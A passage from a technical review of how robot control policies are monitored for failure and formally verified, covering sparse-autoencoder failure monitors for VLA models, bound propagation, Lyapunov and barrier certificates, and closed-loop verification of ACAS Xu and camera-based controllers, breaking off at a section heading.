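*SAFE* also covers 13 tasks on a real Franka arm, with 30 successes and 30 failures each. One of its versions performed best there, and the other was close to the best alternative. But collecting 390 failures takes a lot of work, and could be dangerous with a robot that does more than move household objects. The conformal guarantee also doesn't cover *SAFE*'s intended use, because the researchers set the threshold on familiar tasks and then applied it to new ones.

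### Do readable features work better?

A person can't see what is going wrong from an alarm based on thousands of activations. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) address this with a method called MIND. It uses a sparse autoencoder to split a policy's activations into features, names as many features as possible, and bases the alarm only on the named ones. They also built the same kind of monitor from the raw activations, which let them test whether readable features make failures easier to detect.

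This way of naming features relies less on human judgement than earlier methods did. Ahmed and colleagues first fixed a list of concepts, including states such as "bowl grasped" and upcoming actions such as "gripper closes next". They named a feature after a concept only if the concept was true at least 90% of the time when the feature was active, and the feature was active at least 5% of the time when the concept was true. The name then had to pass the same test on rollouts they hadn't used to choose it. In OpenVLA, many names passed on new starting layouts, and some even passed on a new task. No individual neuron passed for any concept.

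A feature name that passes can still mislead someone steering the robot. When Ahmed and colleagues forced single features in OpenVLA to a high value, the arm moved in the named direction for 12 of 14 concepts. But in π0.5, forcing a feature named for movement in one direction cut the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the reversal to how π0.5 encodes its actions, because activation directions that a probe found using labelled data had the same problem.

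For each named feature, the monitor records whether it is active now, how much of the time it was active over the last 4, 16 and 64 frames, and how often it has recently switched on or off. In the main version, the failure score is a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights learned from successful and failed rollouts. Without the record of past activity, OpenVLA's AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.81 on the Object suite and from 0.92 to 0.79 on Goal.

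This table gives the AUROC of each monitor, with its false-alarm rate in brackets:

| Policy and task | Raw activations | Named features |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 1.00 (2%) | 1.00 (3%) |
| OpenVLA, Object | 0.91 (7%) | 0.89 (5%) |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.92 (7%) | 0.92 (5%) |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.60 (4%) | 0.58 (4%) |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.63 (3%) | 0.72 (2%) |
| π0.5, four simulated tasks | 0.988 (6%) | 0.991 (3%) |
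| π0.5, real robot, pot and lid | 0.74 (13%) | 0.70 (13%) |
| π0.5, real robot, cups | 0.61 (13%) | 0.60 (0%) |

On π0.5 in simulation, the 95% intervals for the two AUROCs overlap almost completely, at 0.973 to 0.999 for raw activations and 0.980 to 1.000 for named features. Using named features halved the false-alarm rate, but the test had only 88 successful rollouts, so the difference is about three false alarms against five. Named features also detected 99% of the 77 failures, compared with 95% for raw activations, a difference of about three rollouts.

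The real robot, a Franka arm with a five-fingered hand, had to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot in one task, and stack cups in the other. It failed in 11 of 19 attempts with the pot and 14 of 22 with the cups. The intervals for both monitors included 0.5 on both tasks, so neither monitor was demonstrably better than guessing. A variant that averaged several scores reached 0.84 on the pot task, where it caught 8 of the 11 failures and raised one false alarm in the eight successes. But this was the best of several variants that Ahmed and colleagues had fixed in advance, so 0.84 is probably optimistic.

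Ahmed and colleagues blame the short recordings for the weaker results on the real robot. The operator stopped a failing arm after about two seconds, so only 9 to 14% of the frames in a failed attempt came after it had gone wrong. In the OpenVLA simulations, failed rollouts ran until the time limit, so the share was 64 to 66%. When the team cut the OpenVLA training data to the same number of attempts as on the real robot, the median AUROC was still 0.86 to 1.00, so the small number of attempts can't be the main problem. If they are right, the near-perfect simulation results partly reflect how long the monitor could watch a robot that had already failed, but a nurse standing next to the robot needs the alarm in the first two seconds.

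### Does the explanation help?

MIND can also list the concepts that contributed most to an alarm. For example, the feature for "gripper closes next" might be active while the feature for "gripper near bowl" isn't, which suggests that the gripper is closing too early. A language model turns this record into a short written diagnosis.

The language model identified the right category of failure for 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures, while a simple mechanical rule using the same record was right for 16. On the real pot task, the language model was right for three of eight failures and the rule for four. Most of the language model's statements matched the record, but Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the record lacks the concepts needed to tell some failures apart.

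This is weak support for the claim that understanding a policy makes its failures easier to predict. Replacing raw activations with named features barely reduced accuracy, which is useful to anyone who wants to inspect an alarm. But it clearly did not improve detection, and the names are used only to select which features go into the alarm. The π0.5 monitor used 4,425 named features for 31 concepts, so nobody could follow its calculation by eye.

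MIND also learns only what activations look like when a rollout is failing. The experiment does not show whether named features could help predict which mugs or kitchens will cause failure.

### Is there time to act?

In simulation on π0.5, the median alarm came 10 steps after the failure began when the monitor used named features, and 25 steps after when it used raw activations. At the real arm's rate of 20 steps a second, these delays would be 0.5 and 1.25 seconds. So these monitors typically detect a failure soon after it starts rather than predict it.

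When a failure starts also depends partly on how the start is defined. Ahmed and colleagues use the last moment when the robot drops the object, or the time by which 90% of successful rollouts had reached a stage that the failed one never reaches, whichever is earlier. An arm that stalls may have been failing long before that deadline. Seligmann and colleagues don't mark the start, because they consider the choice arbitrary when a policy can retry. In *SAFE*, people marked when each rollout failed or needed help. *SAFE* reports that its monitor can detect failures early and potentially before they happen, but in its real-robot examples the alarm came after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped out of the gripper.

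On two of OpenVLA's suites, 29 to 38% of the raw-activation monitor's alarms came before the failure, compared with 7 to 21% for the best version with named features. Ahmed and colleagues treat this as a weakness of the raw activations, arguing that the early alarms react to incidental differences between rollouts. But the raw activations may instead contain an early warning that the named features lose. Testing the early alarms on new tasks could help settle this, since incidental differences are less likely to carry over.

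A score that appears to detect failure may also be measuring little more than elapsed time. Failed rollouts usually last longer than successful ones, so any score that accumulates over time will eventually separate them. Römer and colleagues found that accumulating scores over the whole rollout could increase accuracy but made detection much slower. MIND detects failures sooner than a time limit does. The named features raised an alarm 10 to 28 steps after the failure began, compared with 49 to 158 steps for an alarm that went off once a rollout had outlasted 95% of successful ones.

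Reducing false alarms also delays the warning. VLA-FAIL smooths its mismatch score by adding 10% of the newest value to 90% of the previous smoothed score. If the mismatch jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the smoothed score passes 0.5 only after seven new chunks, which takes 5.6 seconds if the robot computes a chunk every 0.8 seconds. That delay may be fine if the robot is retrying a grasp, but it is too long if the arm is swinging towards somebody. The score based on unusual activations needs no smoothing, so it can react faster.

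After an alarm, the robot can stop, move back to an earlier position or ask a person for help. Stopping is usually safe for an arm holding a mug above a table, but not for a humanoid in mid-stride. Moving back gives the policy another try, but it may fail in the same way if the same glare is still on the mug. A person can take over and finish the task, and Seligmann and colleagues suggest using such corrections to train the policy further. They leave recovery to future work, and MIND has no recovery method, so neither paper's detection rates show how many failures an alarm would prevent. Seligmann and colleagues also say that a robot working around people can't rely on their monitor alone for safety.

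## What can formal verification prove about a neural network controller?

Formal verification happens before the robot moves, and a successful proof applies to every rollout from a given set of starting states. The set usually contains infinitely many states, so testing could not cover them all. A monitor can react only to the current rollout, and its alarm may come too late.

### A model, a network and a specification

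A proof about a controller needs a model of the robot's physics, the network itself and a specification. Take a cart on a straight track. Its position *x* is its distance in metres from a target, negative on the left and positive on the right. At each step the controller outputs a command *u*, and the model of the physics is

*x*′ = *x* + 0.5*u*

where *x*′ is the position at the next step. The network has two neurons:

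*u* = −ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The specification is that a cart starting anywhere between −1 and 1 never leaves that range.

A person can solve this example by hand. Whichever side of the target the cart is on, one neuron outputs zero and the command is −*x*, so the cart halves its distance from the target at each step. If it starts in [−1, 1], it will be in [−0.5, 0.5] one step later. Nobody can simplify a network of thousands of neurons this way, but this example has a known answer, so it shows how close each verification method gets.

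Some proofs cover only the network and leave out the physics. For example, an engineer could prove that the network always pushes the cart left when the cart is to the right of the target. That doesn't prove the cart is safe. If the motor were five times as strong, the model would be *x*′ = *x* + 2.5*u*. The same network would still push the cart toward the target, but the cart would overshoot further each time, moving from 1 to −1.5 to 2.25.

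This difference mattered for ACAS Xu, a system that tells drones how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Researchers had compressed its large table of rules into 45 neural networks, and an early prototype of these networks became a standard test for verifiers. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) used it to show that a new verifier could handle networks ten times larger than earlier tools could. But most work on these networks checks a single output, according to *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022). A typical check is whether the network commands a turn when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

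Bak and Tran studied the closed loop instead. They defined a collision as the two aircraft being less than 500 feet apart, and worked backwards from those states one second at a time to find earlier states that could lead there. They assumed perfect sensors, a drone that obeys instantly, and another aircraft that flies in a straight line. Even so, they found cases where the drone followed the networks' advice into a collision. When they restricted the drone's speed further, they proved that a version of the system with rounded inputs was safe.

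### Bounding every case at once

The simplest way to cover all the cart's starting positions is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range. If *x* is in [−1, 1], each neuron's output is in [0, 1], so *u* is in [−1, 1]. Adding half of *u*, which is in [−0.5, 0.5], to *x* puts *x*′ in [−1.5, 1.5].

This proves nothing, because the cart is supposed to go no further than 1. The calculation treats the position and the command as independent. The cart could reach −1.5 only if it were at −1 and received the command −1, but at −1 the network outputs +1.

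The range [−1.5, 1.5] is an over-approximation: it contains every position the cart can reach and some that it can't. Verifiers rely on over-approximations because if the range avoids a forbidden zone, the cart must avoid it too. If the range overlaps the zone, the cart may still be safe, since the overlap may contain only positions it can't reach.

One remedy is to split the starting range at zero and analyze each half separately. If *x* is in [0, 1], the second neuron outputs zero, *u* is in [−1, 0], and *x*′ is in [−0.5, 1]. The left half gives [−1, 0.5]. Together they give [−1, 1], which proves that the cart stays in range. As with the toy version of Pong, the proof holds for unlimited time, because the cart is still in its starting range after every step.

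A better remedy is to track how each quantity depends on *x*. On the right half, ReLU(*x*) equals *x* and ReLU(−*x*) equals 0, so *u* = −*x* and *x*′ = 0.5*x*, which is between 0 and 0.5. The left half gives [−0.5, 0]. These linear bounds recover the true range because the position and the command now partly cancel.

If a neuron's input could be positive or negative, no single line matches ReLU, so a verifier uses one line above it and one below. For an input *z* between −*a* and *b*, these are

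*αz* ≤ ReLU(*z*) ≤ *b*(*z* + *a*)/(*a* + *b*)

where *α* can be any number from 0 to 1. Without splitting the cart's range, *α* = 0 gives *x*′ ≤ 0.75*x* + 0.25, which is at most 1. With *α* = 1, the bound is *x*′ ≤ 0.25*x* + 0.25, which is at most 0.5. The slope of one line therefore decides whether the verifier finds the true range or one twice as wide.

In a deeper network, a verifier uses linear bound propagation, which works backwards from the output. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons, replaces each neuron with its upper or lower line depending on the sign of its weight, and repeats this layer by layer until only the inputs are left. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) say in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that the method takes about as long as computing a gradient, a routine step in training any network.

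Exact answers take much more computation than loose bounds. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) notes that exact verification of a ReLU network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Most verifiers therefore start with loose bounds and tighten them only where necessary.

### Verified, falsified or unknown

α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues describe, treats the physics, the network and the specification as one long calculation. An engineer enters a range for each state variable and an inequality that should hold for every state within those ranges. The program returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown".

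The program first looks for a counterexample, a state that breaks the specification. It starts with many guesses and repeatedly shifts each one in the direction that makes the violation worse. If a guess leaves the box, the program moves it back inside. If the specification were that the cart's next position is always below 0.4, this search would soon find *x* = 1, where the next position is 0.5. The program would then return "falsified" and that state.

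If the search finds no counterexample, the program calculates linear bounds for the whole box. If these are inconclusive, it uses branch and bound, which cuts the box in two, bounds each half, and cuts again wherever the bounds are still inconclusive. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of these smaller boxes at once. When every box has passed, the program returns "verified".

The choice of which direction to cut affects how quickly the program finishes. One rule multiplies the box's width in each direction by the slope of the linear bound in that direction, and cuts where the product is largest. Suppose a robot's position has a range of 0.2 and a slope of 3, while its speed has a range of 1 and a slope of 0.5. The products are 0.6 and 0.5, so the program cuts the position range even though the speed range is wider.

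"Unknown" means the program ran out of time before it could decide whether the property holds. Suppose an engineer tries to prove, using only interval arithmetic, that the cart ends its first step within 0.52 of the target, which is true. With 10 equal pieces on each side of zero, the bound is 0.55, and she would need more than 25 per side to get it below 0.52. An "unknown" is therefore not evidence that the controller is unsafe. Cutting also takes more computation as the number of state variables grows. With six variables, 20 pieces per variable make 64 million boxes, which is one reason proofs have mostly covered small systems.

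### Following the robot over many steps

To find where a robot could be after ten steps, a verifier can use the range it calculated for each step as the starting range for the next. This produces a series of over-approximations of the robot's reachable sets. An engineer can then check whether any of them touches a forbidden zone.

Any looseness in one step carries over into the next, where it can grow. The cart shows how much this depends on the method:

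| Method | Range after 1 step | Range after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals, no splitting | ±1.5 | ±57.7 |
| Intervals, split at zero | ±1 | ±1 |
| Linear bounds, split at zero | ±0.5 | ±0.001 |
| True range | ±0.5 | ±0.001 |

Everett identifies this compounding as a fundamental difficulty of verifying closed loops. It resembles the compounding of a policy's own errors, but here the calculation can get worse even when the robot behaves perfectly.

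Errors can grow even if the verifier calculates each step exactly, because it has to store the result as a simple shape. For example, if a robot's possible states form a square and its dynamics rotate that square by 45° at each step, an upright box around the rotated square has to be about 1.41 times as wide. If the verifier then rotates that box and draws a new one around it at every step, the box will be 16 times too wide after eight steps, although the true square will be back in its original position.

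More flexible shapes reduce this problem. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning* (Shen and Chou, 2026) describes each set with a Taylor model, a polynomial plus a small interval that covers the polynomial's error. The polynomial records how the state variables depend on one another, so the set can keep the shape of a turned square. The calculation is fast enough to repeat while a robot plans. In tests on a robot that pushes a T-shaped block, including on real hardware, the planner favoured movements that kept the reachable sets small.

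A proof based on ten reachable sets covers only ten steps, unless one of the sets fits inside the starting set, as the cart's did. To prove stability, or safety over unlimited time, engineers usually use a certificate, an extra function that reduces a claim about the whole future to a check of a single step.

### Proving that a robot settles

A cart with its motor switched off also stays between −1 and 1, but it never reaches the target. To prove that a controlled cart reaches it, an engineer can look for a Lyapunov function *V*, a measure similar to energy that is zero at the target and falls at every step. For the cart, *V* = *x*² works. Since *x*′ = 0.5*x*, each step reduces *V* from *x*² to 0.25*x*², for example from 1 to 0.25 and then to 0.0625.

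In general, let *g*(*x*) be the next state of the robot under its controller, *x*\* the target, and *S* a set of states that the robot never leaves once inside. The conditions are

*V*(*x*\*) = 0

*V*(*x*) > 0 for every other *x* in *S*

*V*(*g*(*x*)) ≤ (1 − *κ*)*V*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*

where *κ* is a positive number. In words, *V* is lowest at the target, and from anywhere in *S* it loses at least a fixed fraction of its value at every step. For the cart, *κ* is 0.75. A robot that meets these conditions will approach the target from every state in *S*. The verifier never has to follow a whole rollout, because the last condition compares only one state with the next.

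Verifiers work on boxes, but *S* is usually a curved region where *V* is below some level *ρ*. Older methods proved that *V* falls throughout a box, then took the largest region of this kind that fit inside the box. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) checks a weaker condition for every state in the box. Either *V* is at least *ρ*, and the proof doesn't cover that state, or *V* falls by the required fraction and the next state is still in the box.

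A two-dimensional system almost identical to the cart illustrates the gain. The older methods certify only a circle inside the square of states, or 79% of its area, while the new condition certifies the whole square. The gain grows with the number of dimensions, since in six dimensions a ball would fill only 8% of its box. For a simulated quadrotor, training could not satisfy the older condition, which required *V* to fall even at states from which the controller might not recover.

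The size of the certified region matters as much as the proof. Shi, Li and colleagues point out in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) that a controller could pass trivially if *V* were above *ρ* almost everywhere, since the proof would then cover almost no states. On their hardest task, a quadrotor that has to estimate its state from sensor readings, the certified region fills only about 0.1% of the box. In eight dimensions, though, a smaller box with that volume could still be 43% as wide as the full box in every direction.

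A proof can also allow for disturbances of limited size. If somebody nudges the cart by up to 0.2 at each step, then *x*′ = 0.5*x* + *w*, where *w* is between −0.2 and 0.2. Starting from 1, the greatest possible distance falls to 0.7, then 0.55, and levels off at 0.4. Li and colleagues give a general condition for such cases,

*V*(*x*′) ≤ (1 − *κ*)*V*(*x*) + *ψ*(*w*)

where *ψ*(*w*) is the amount that a disturbance *w* can add to *V*. If these additions are small enough compared with *κρ*, the robot stays in the region where *V* is at most *ρ*, though it may never come to rest at the target.

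### Proving that a robot stays safe for all time

Many robots don't need to settle anywhere. An arm that sorts parts all day only has to stay out of the zone where people put their hands. For this an engineer can use a barrier function *h*, which is zero or positive in a safe set and negative outside it. The safe set must contain all the starting states and none of the forbidden ones. If the robot moves in steps, it is enough that

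*h*(*g*(*x*)) ≥ (1 − *γ*)*h*(*x*) whenever *h*(*x*) ≥ 0

for some *γ* between 0 and 1. The right-hand side is never negative in the safe set, so a robot that starts there can't leave. For the cart, *h* = 1 − *x*² works, because the next value, 1 − 0.25*x*², is never lower than the current one. The cart with its motor off passes this test too, although it fails the test for stability.

Li and colleagues give the version for continuous motion, where *f* is the rate at which the state changes and *π* is the controller:

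∇*h*(*x*) · *f*(*x*, *π*(*x*)) ≥ −*γh*(*x*) whenever *h*(*x*) ≥ 0

The left-hand side is how fast *h* changes as the robot moves, and *γ* here can be any positive number. The condition lets the robot approach danger, but the maximum speed of approach falls as *h* shrinks. If *h* is the gap in centimetres between the arm and the hand zone, and *γ* is 0.5 per second, the arm may close the gap at up to 5 cm per second when it is 10 cm away, but at no more than 0.5 cm per second when it is 1 cm away.

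The hard part is finding a suitable *h*. The distance to an obstacle often isn't enough, because a car 20 metres from a wall at 30 metres per second hasn't hit anything yet but can't avoid doing so. If its brakes slow it by 6 metres per second every second, it needs 75 metres to stop. A valid *h* would have to subtract the stopping distance from the gap, which gives −55 and correctly puts the car outside the safe set. (Barrier functions can also correct a controller while the robot is running.)

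### Training a controller together with its proof

For most robots, nobody can guess a Lyapunov or barrier function as simple as *x*², so researchers often make the certificate a second neural network and train it together with the controller. *Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2020) uses a learner, which adjusts both networks, and a falsifier, which searches for states that violate the Lyapunov conditions. The learner then trains on those states, and the cycle repeats.

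Suppose the cart's controller is *u* = −*kx*, training starts with *k* = 5, and *V* must fall to a quarter of its value at each step. The cart then moves from *x* to −1.5*x*, which multiplies *V* by 2.25. The falsifier finds the worst violation at the ends of the range, where *V* rises from 1 to 2.25 instead of falling to 0.25. The learner reduces *k* until the violation disappears at *k* = 3. One counterexample is enough here because the controller is a straight line. In a real network, correcting the controller's output at one state can cause a violation at another, so Yang and colleagues add each new batch of counterexamples to the training set.

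Falsifiers differ in how thoroughly they search. Dai and colleagues, in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021), used an exact solver to find the states with the largest violations. Yang and colleagues showed that a quick gradient search is good enough during training, so the slow verifier has to run only after training. The quick search can miss counterexamples, but the proof depends only on the final verification.

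However, Shi and colleagues observe that training on counterexamples can produce a controller for which nobody can find a violation, but whose bounds are so loose that the proof takes hours. Their alternative, certified training, divides the state space into boxes and adjusts the networks so that the verifier's bounds pass in as many boxes as possible, splitting the difficult boxes as training goes on. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) applies a similar idea to barrier functions, with the aim of eliminating the cycle of training and checking.

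For a quadrotor whose controller receives the true state, certified training cut the verification time from 1.1 hours to 144 seconds, and the certified region was 16 times as large. Reusing the boxes from training cut the time further, to 49 seconds. For the quadrotor that has to estimate its state, certified training with reused boxes cut the time from 8.9 hours to 0.8 hours, and the certified region was 164 times as large. Without the reused boxes, the verifier hadn't finished after 12 hours. Even with them, it examined 2.7 billion boxes.

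### What engineers can learn from a counterexample

A counterexample to a safety rule is a prediction that the controller will fail from a particular state. An engineer can check it by running the controller from that state in simulation or on a real robot.

In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) used this kind of verification on policies for the Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot. Each policy received seven distance readings from laser sensors, plus the direction and distance of the target, and chose between moving forward, turning left and turning right. Amir and colleagues trained policies with three algorithms and kept 780 that had succeeded in at least 96% of attempts during training. Their scores gave no reason to prefer one policy to another.

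The verifier showed that the policies differed. Some would drive into an obstacle straight ahead even though they could have turned away from it. Others could get stuck turning right and left repeatedly. Turning on the spot doesn't change the robot's position, so after a right turn and a left turn its sensors give the same readings as before. The policy always responds to the same readings in the same way, so the robot never escapes. In one simulated case, adding an obstacle 30° to the robot's left changed the readings enough for it to escape the loop and reach the target. Few people would expect a robot to do worse with fewer obstacles. Tests on a physical Turtlebot confirmed that the policies the verifier had flagged were flawed.

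These counterexamples identify both the trigger and the behaviour of a failure mode, which most monitors and studies of a network's internals have not done. But a counterexample proves only that a failure can happen, not how often it will. Amir and colleagues allowed any combination of sensor readings, because a robot without a map could meet any arrangement of obstacles. Some of those combinations may never occur in a particular building.

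A single counterexample also doesn't show how far the problem extends. To find out, an engineer can keep splitting the box after the first counterexample and record which parts pass. Suppose the cart with the motor that is five times too strong is required to be between −1 and 1 after its next step. The first counterexample might be *x* = 1. Further splitting would show that the cart meets the requirement whenever it is within about 0.66 metres of the target. Starting the cart closer to the target would only delay the failure, because it overshoots further each time. But if the engineer cut the motor back to its normal strength whenever the cart was more than 0.66 metres from the target, the cart would always stay between −1 and 1.

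Some counterexamples reveal a fault in the certificate instead of the controller. Suppose the cart's controller is *u* = −3*x*, which moves the cart from 1 to −0.5 to 0.25, and training has produced a *V* equal to *x* on the right of the target and −10*x* on the left. On the first step, *V* rises from 1 to 5, which violates the Lyapunov condition even though the cart is getting closer to the target. An engineer should therefore simulate the robot from the counterexample before trying to repair the controller.

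A verifier can find only the kinds of failure that somebody has specified. For example, a check for two-step loops would miss a robot that repeats a longer cycle.

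## How far do the proofs reach, and why can a verified controller still fail?

Most proofs that cover a robot's whole closed loop are for small systems. The coded examples in the α,β-CROWN tutorial by Li and colleagues have one or two state variables, and one example's network has two hidden layers of only 16 neurons each. Even the hardest of the quadrotor proofs by Shi's group, with its 2.7 billion boxes, covered only eight dimensions. An arm with seven joints has 14 state variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, not counting the position of the mug.

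### What verifiers can handle

The range of situations a proof must cover often matters more than the size of the network. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's annual contest, in which seven tools competed on 25 sets of problems and α,β-CROWN came first. One set uses the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs and 300 neurons each, and another uses VGG-16, an image-recognition network with about 138 million parameters.

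A typical verification problem is to prove that a network gives the same answer for every slightly altered version of one image. These versions are a tiny part of all possible inputs, so the bounds can stay fairly tight even in a big network. A stability proof, however, has to cover every state in a region.

Better algorithms only partly make up for this. The α,β-CROWN team says a technique it added in 2025 can more than halve the time for proofs with neural Lyapunov functions. But every extra state variable still multiplies the number of boxes.

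A tool in the contest earns 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and nothing for "unknown", but loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers usually don't know the right answers in advance, so if two tools disagree, they run the network on the alleged counterexample to check whether it violates the specification. A tool that wrongly returns "verified" therefore loses points only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

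These problems mostly concern a network by itself. Closed loops with neural network controllers have their own category in another annual competition, ARCH-COMP. Two VNN-COMP tools, CORA and NNV, can also analyse closed loops.

Several tools accept recurrent networks, which carry numbers from one step to the next as memory. In a closed loop, this memory is part of the state, so if the cart's controller carried over 16 numbers, a verifier would have to cover 17 state variables instead of one. For networks too large for its usual methods, NNV offers an alternative that uses conformal prediction, which gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

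### Why cameras are hard

A closed-loop proof needs a formula for every part of the loop, but nobody has one that turns the position of a mug, the lamp above it and the scratches on the table into the pixels of a photograph. It is hard even to define which images the proof should cover. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, point out that not every array of pixel values is a possible photograph.

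A verifier can cover all images whose pixels differ only slightly from those of a given photograph. But turning the camera by a degree or two may change every pixel. A range of pixel values wide enough to include the new image would also include a vast number of meaningless images, making the bounds on the robot's next action too loose to prove anything.

One solution is to write a formula for a simplified picture. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) divides a simulated scene into objects and describes how each one moves in the image when the state changes. For example, if a pendulum's angle is between 40° and 45°, its picture rotates by an angle in the same range. The method calculates linear bounds on every pixel of each object and on how much of that pixel the object covers. It then combines the objects into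 one image.

Suppose a black rod covers between 20% and 70% of a pixel on a white background. If black is 0 and white is 1, the pixel's brightness is between 0.3 and 0.8. An ordinary verifier can use such ranges to bound the controller's command, and then the robot's next state.

Estornell and colleagues tested this on three standard simulations: a pendulum, a pole on a cart, and Acrobot, an arm with two links. Reinforcement learning produced the controllers, which were networks with six layers. The table gives the time in seconds to bound the image at one time step:

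| Image size in pixels | Pendulum | Pole on a cart | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 0.12 | 2.48 | 2.34 |
| 25 × 25 | 0.36 | 4.83 | 4.92 |
| 50 × 50 | 1.13 | 5.96 | 6.03 |
| 100 × 100 | 4.32 | 17.28 | 26.20 |

The largest images have 100 times as many pixels as the smallest but took only 7 to 36 times as long, so the number of pixels is not the worst problem. The calculated reachable sets were useful for several steps ahead, although they widened over time, especially for Acrobot's second link. They also tended to be looser for larger images, possibly because larger images are harder to bound or because the controllers trained on them behave less predictably.

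The main limitation is that the scene must consist of separate objects that move in known, simple ways, such as a rod on a plain background. A glossy mug that reflects the window doesn't meet this condition. Estornell and colleagues also say that the method suits simulations, and that applying it to real robots would require further guarantees about how they differ from the simulations.

Other researchers use a generative network that takes the robot's state and a few numbers that vary the details, and outputs a plausible camera image. Together with the controller, it forms a single network that calculates a command from the state, so a verifier can treat it like any other controller with few inputs. But the proof then covers only images that the generative network can generate, so it doesn't cover glare if the network never produces it. Estornell and colleagues warn that reachable sets calculated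 this way may leave out states that the robot can reach.

### Bounding the camera's error

Many robots don't go straight from image to movement. One component estimates the robot's state from the image, and a separate controller uses the estimate to choose a command. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, leave the image out of the proof. They assume that the estimate *x̂* is the true state *x* plus an error *e* of limited size:

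*x̂* = *x* + *e*

They then check whether the robot stays safe even if the error is as harmful as possible at every moment. Suppose the cart's estimated position is wrong by an error *e* of up to 0.2 metres. The cart's next position is then *x*′ = 0.5*x* − 0.5*e*. If it starts 1 metre from the target, its greatest possible distance falls to 0.6 metres, then 0.4, and levels off at 0.2. The cart never leaves its range, but it may never get closer than 0.2 metres to the target.

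If the controller is a neural network, a verifier first calculates all the commands the network might output for the possible estimates, then assumes the worst of them in the rest of the calculation. This is sound but, like any over-approximation, may be pessimistic.

Lin and colleagues argue that assuming a limit on the errors does not make their result less general, because engineers can always choose a limit large enough to contain every error that will occur. But to choose it, engineers have to know how large the errors will be. If they use the largest error measured on 10,000 images, the limit is a test result, and glare that was absent from those images could cause a larger error. If they choose a very high limit to be cautious, the proof may fail for a controller that is safe in practice.

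All these methods need something that is hard to provide for a vision-language-action model (VLA) in a kitchen. Li and colleagues explain that their verifier can represent transformers, the kind of network VLAs are built on, so the network's format isn't the obstacle. But Estornell's controllers saw at most two moving objects, while a VLA has to cope with whatever is on the table. Most VLAs don't output an estimate of the mug's position, so engineers have no position error to bound. A proof would also need a model of how the mug slides in the gripper, and it would have to bound the outputs of a network with billions of adjustable numbers tightly enough to be useful.

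### Searching backwards from a crash

The same mathematics can find failures even when it can't prove safety. Amir and colleagues used verification to find the flawed policies among wheeled-robot policies that had scored equally well in training. Chakraborty and Bansal adapted reachability analysis to find similar failures in camera-based controllers.

One of their examples is a simulated Cessna that has to taxi along the centre line of a runway at 5 metres per second. A neural network estimates the aircraft's heading and distance from the centre line using pictures from a camera on the right wing, and a simple formula uses those estimates to steer it back towards the line. The aircraft fails if it gets 10 metres or more from the line, so its safety margin is 10 metres minus its distance from the line.

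For each starting state, Chakraborty and Bansal wanted to know the smallest margin that the aircraft would ever have. They calculated this backwards in time, using the rule that

smallest future margin = the lower of the current margin and the smallest future margin of the next state

If the result is zero or below, the aircraft will leave the runway. The calculation requires only the command the controller gives in each state. The researchers therefore placed the simulated aircraft in each of 101 × 101 × 101 combinations of sideways position, position along the runway and heading. For each combination, a flight simulator drew the view from the wing, producing about a million images in all, and the researchers recorded the controller's command.

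They then repeated the calculation for an aircraft whose estimates were always right. If an aircraft leaves the runway with the real network but not with perfect estimates, the network's errors caused the failure. Most of these failures started near the edges of the runway, with the aircraft pointing away from the centre line. In these positions the camera captures only a small part of the runway, and the network's estimates of the aircraft's position are badly wrong.

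This gives engineers a trigger for the failure and an explanation that they can check by adding images of this kind to the training data. Chakraborty and Bansal argue that random simulations would be unlikely to expose such failures. The result also shows why it is hard to set one limit on the estimation error, because a limit high enough for an aircraft pointing off the edge of the runway would be far too pessimistic for one in the middle.

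However, this calculation does not prove safety. The method has to fill in what happens between neighbouring grid points, which are 22 centimetres apart across the runway, and it covers only the lighting conditions in which the simulator drew the images. The approach is also limited to small systems, because the number of images grows so quickly with each added state variable. A grid with 101 values for each of six state variables would have about a trillion points.

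### From one output to the whole flight

A verified controller can still fail if the proof leaves out part of what the robot does. In 2017, the networks in ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance prototype, passed many checks of single outputs. Those checks did not cover the system's closed loop, in which Bak and Tran found collisions five years later.

These results are compatible because checking a single output shows that the advice is acceptable in one range of situations, while a collision depends on a sequence of advice and on how both aircraft move in between. A right turn and a left turn may each be reasonable, but if the networks advise one straight after the other, the drone's second turn cancels its first.

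The same gap can make a controller look worse than it is. Chakraborty and Bansal note that a vision error can be catastrophic for a fast drone near a wall but much less serious in an empty hallway. A network may therefore fail a check of its outputs even though the robot using it would never crash.

Verifiers can close this gap by including the physics in the calculation, as α,β-CROWN does. But then errors in the bounds can build up over time, or engineers need to find a Lyapunov or barrier function. This is why proofs about a single output work for much larger networks than proofs about closed loops do.

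### When the robot differs from its model

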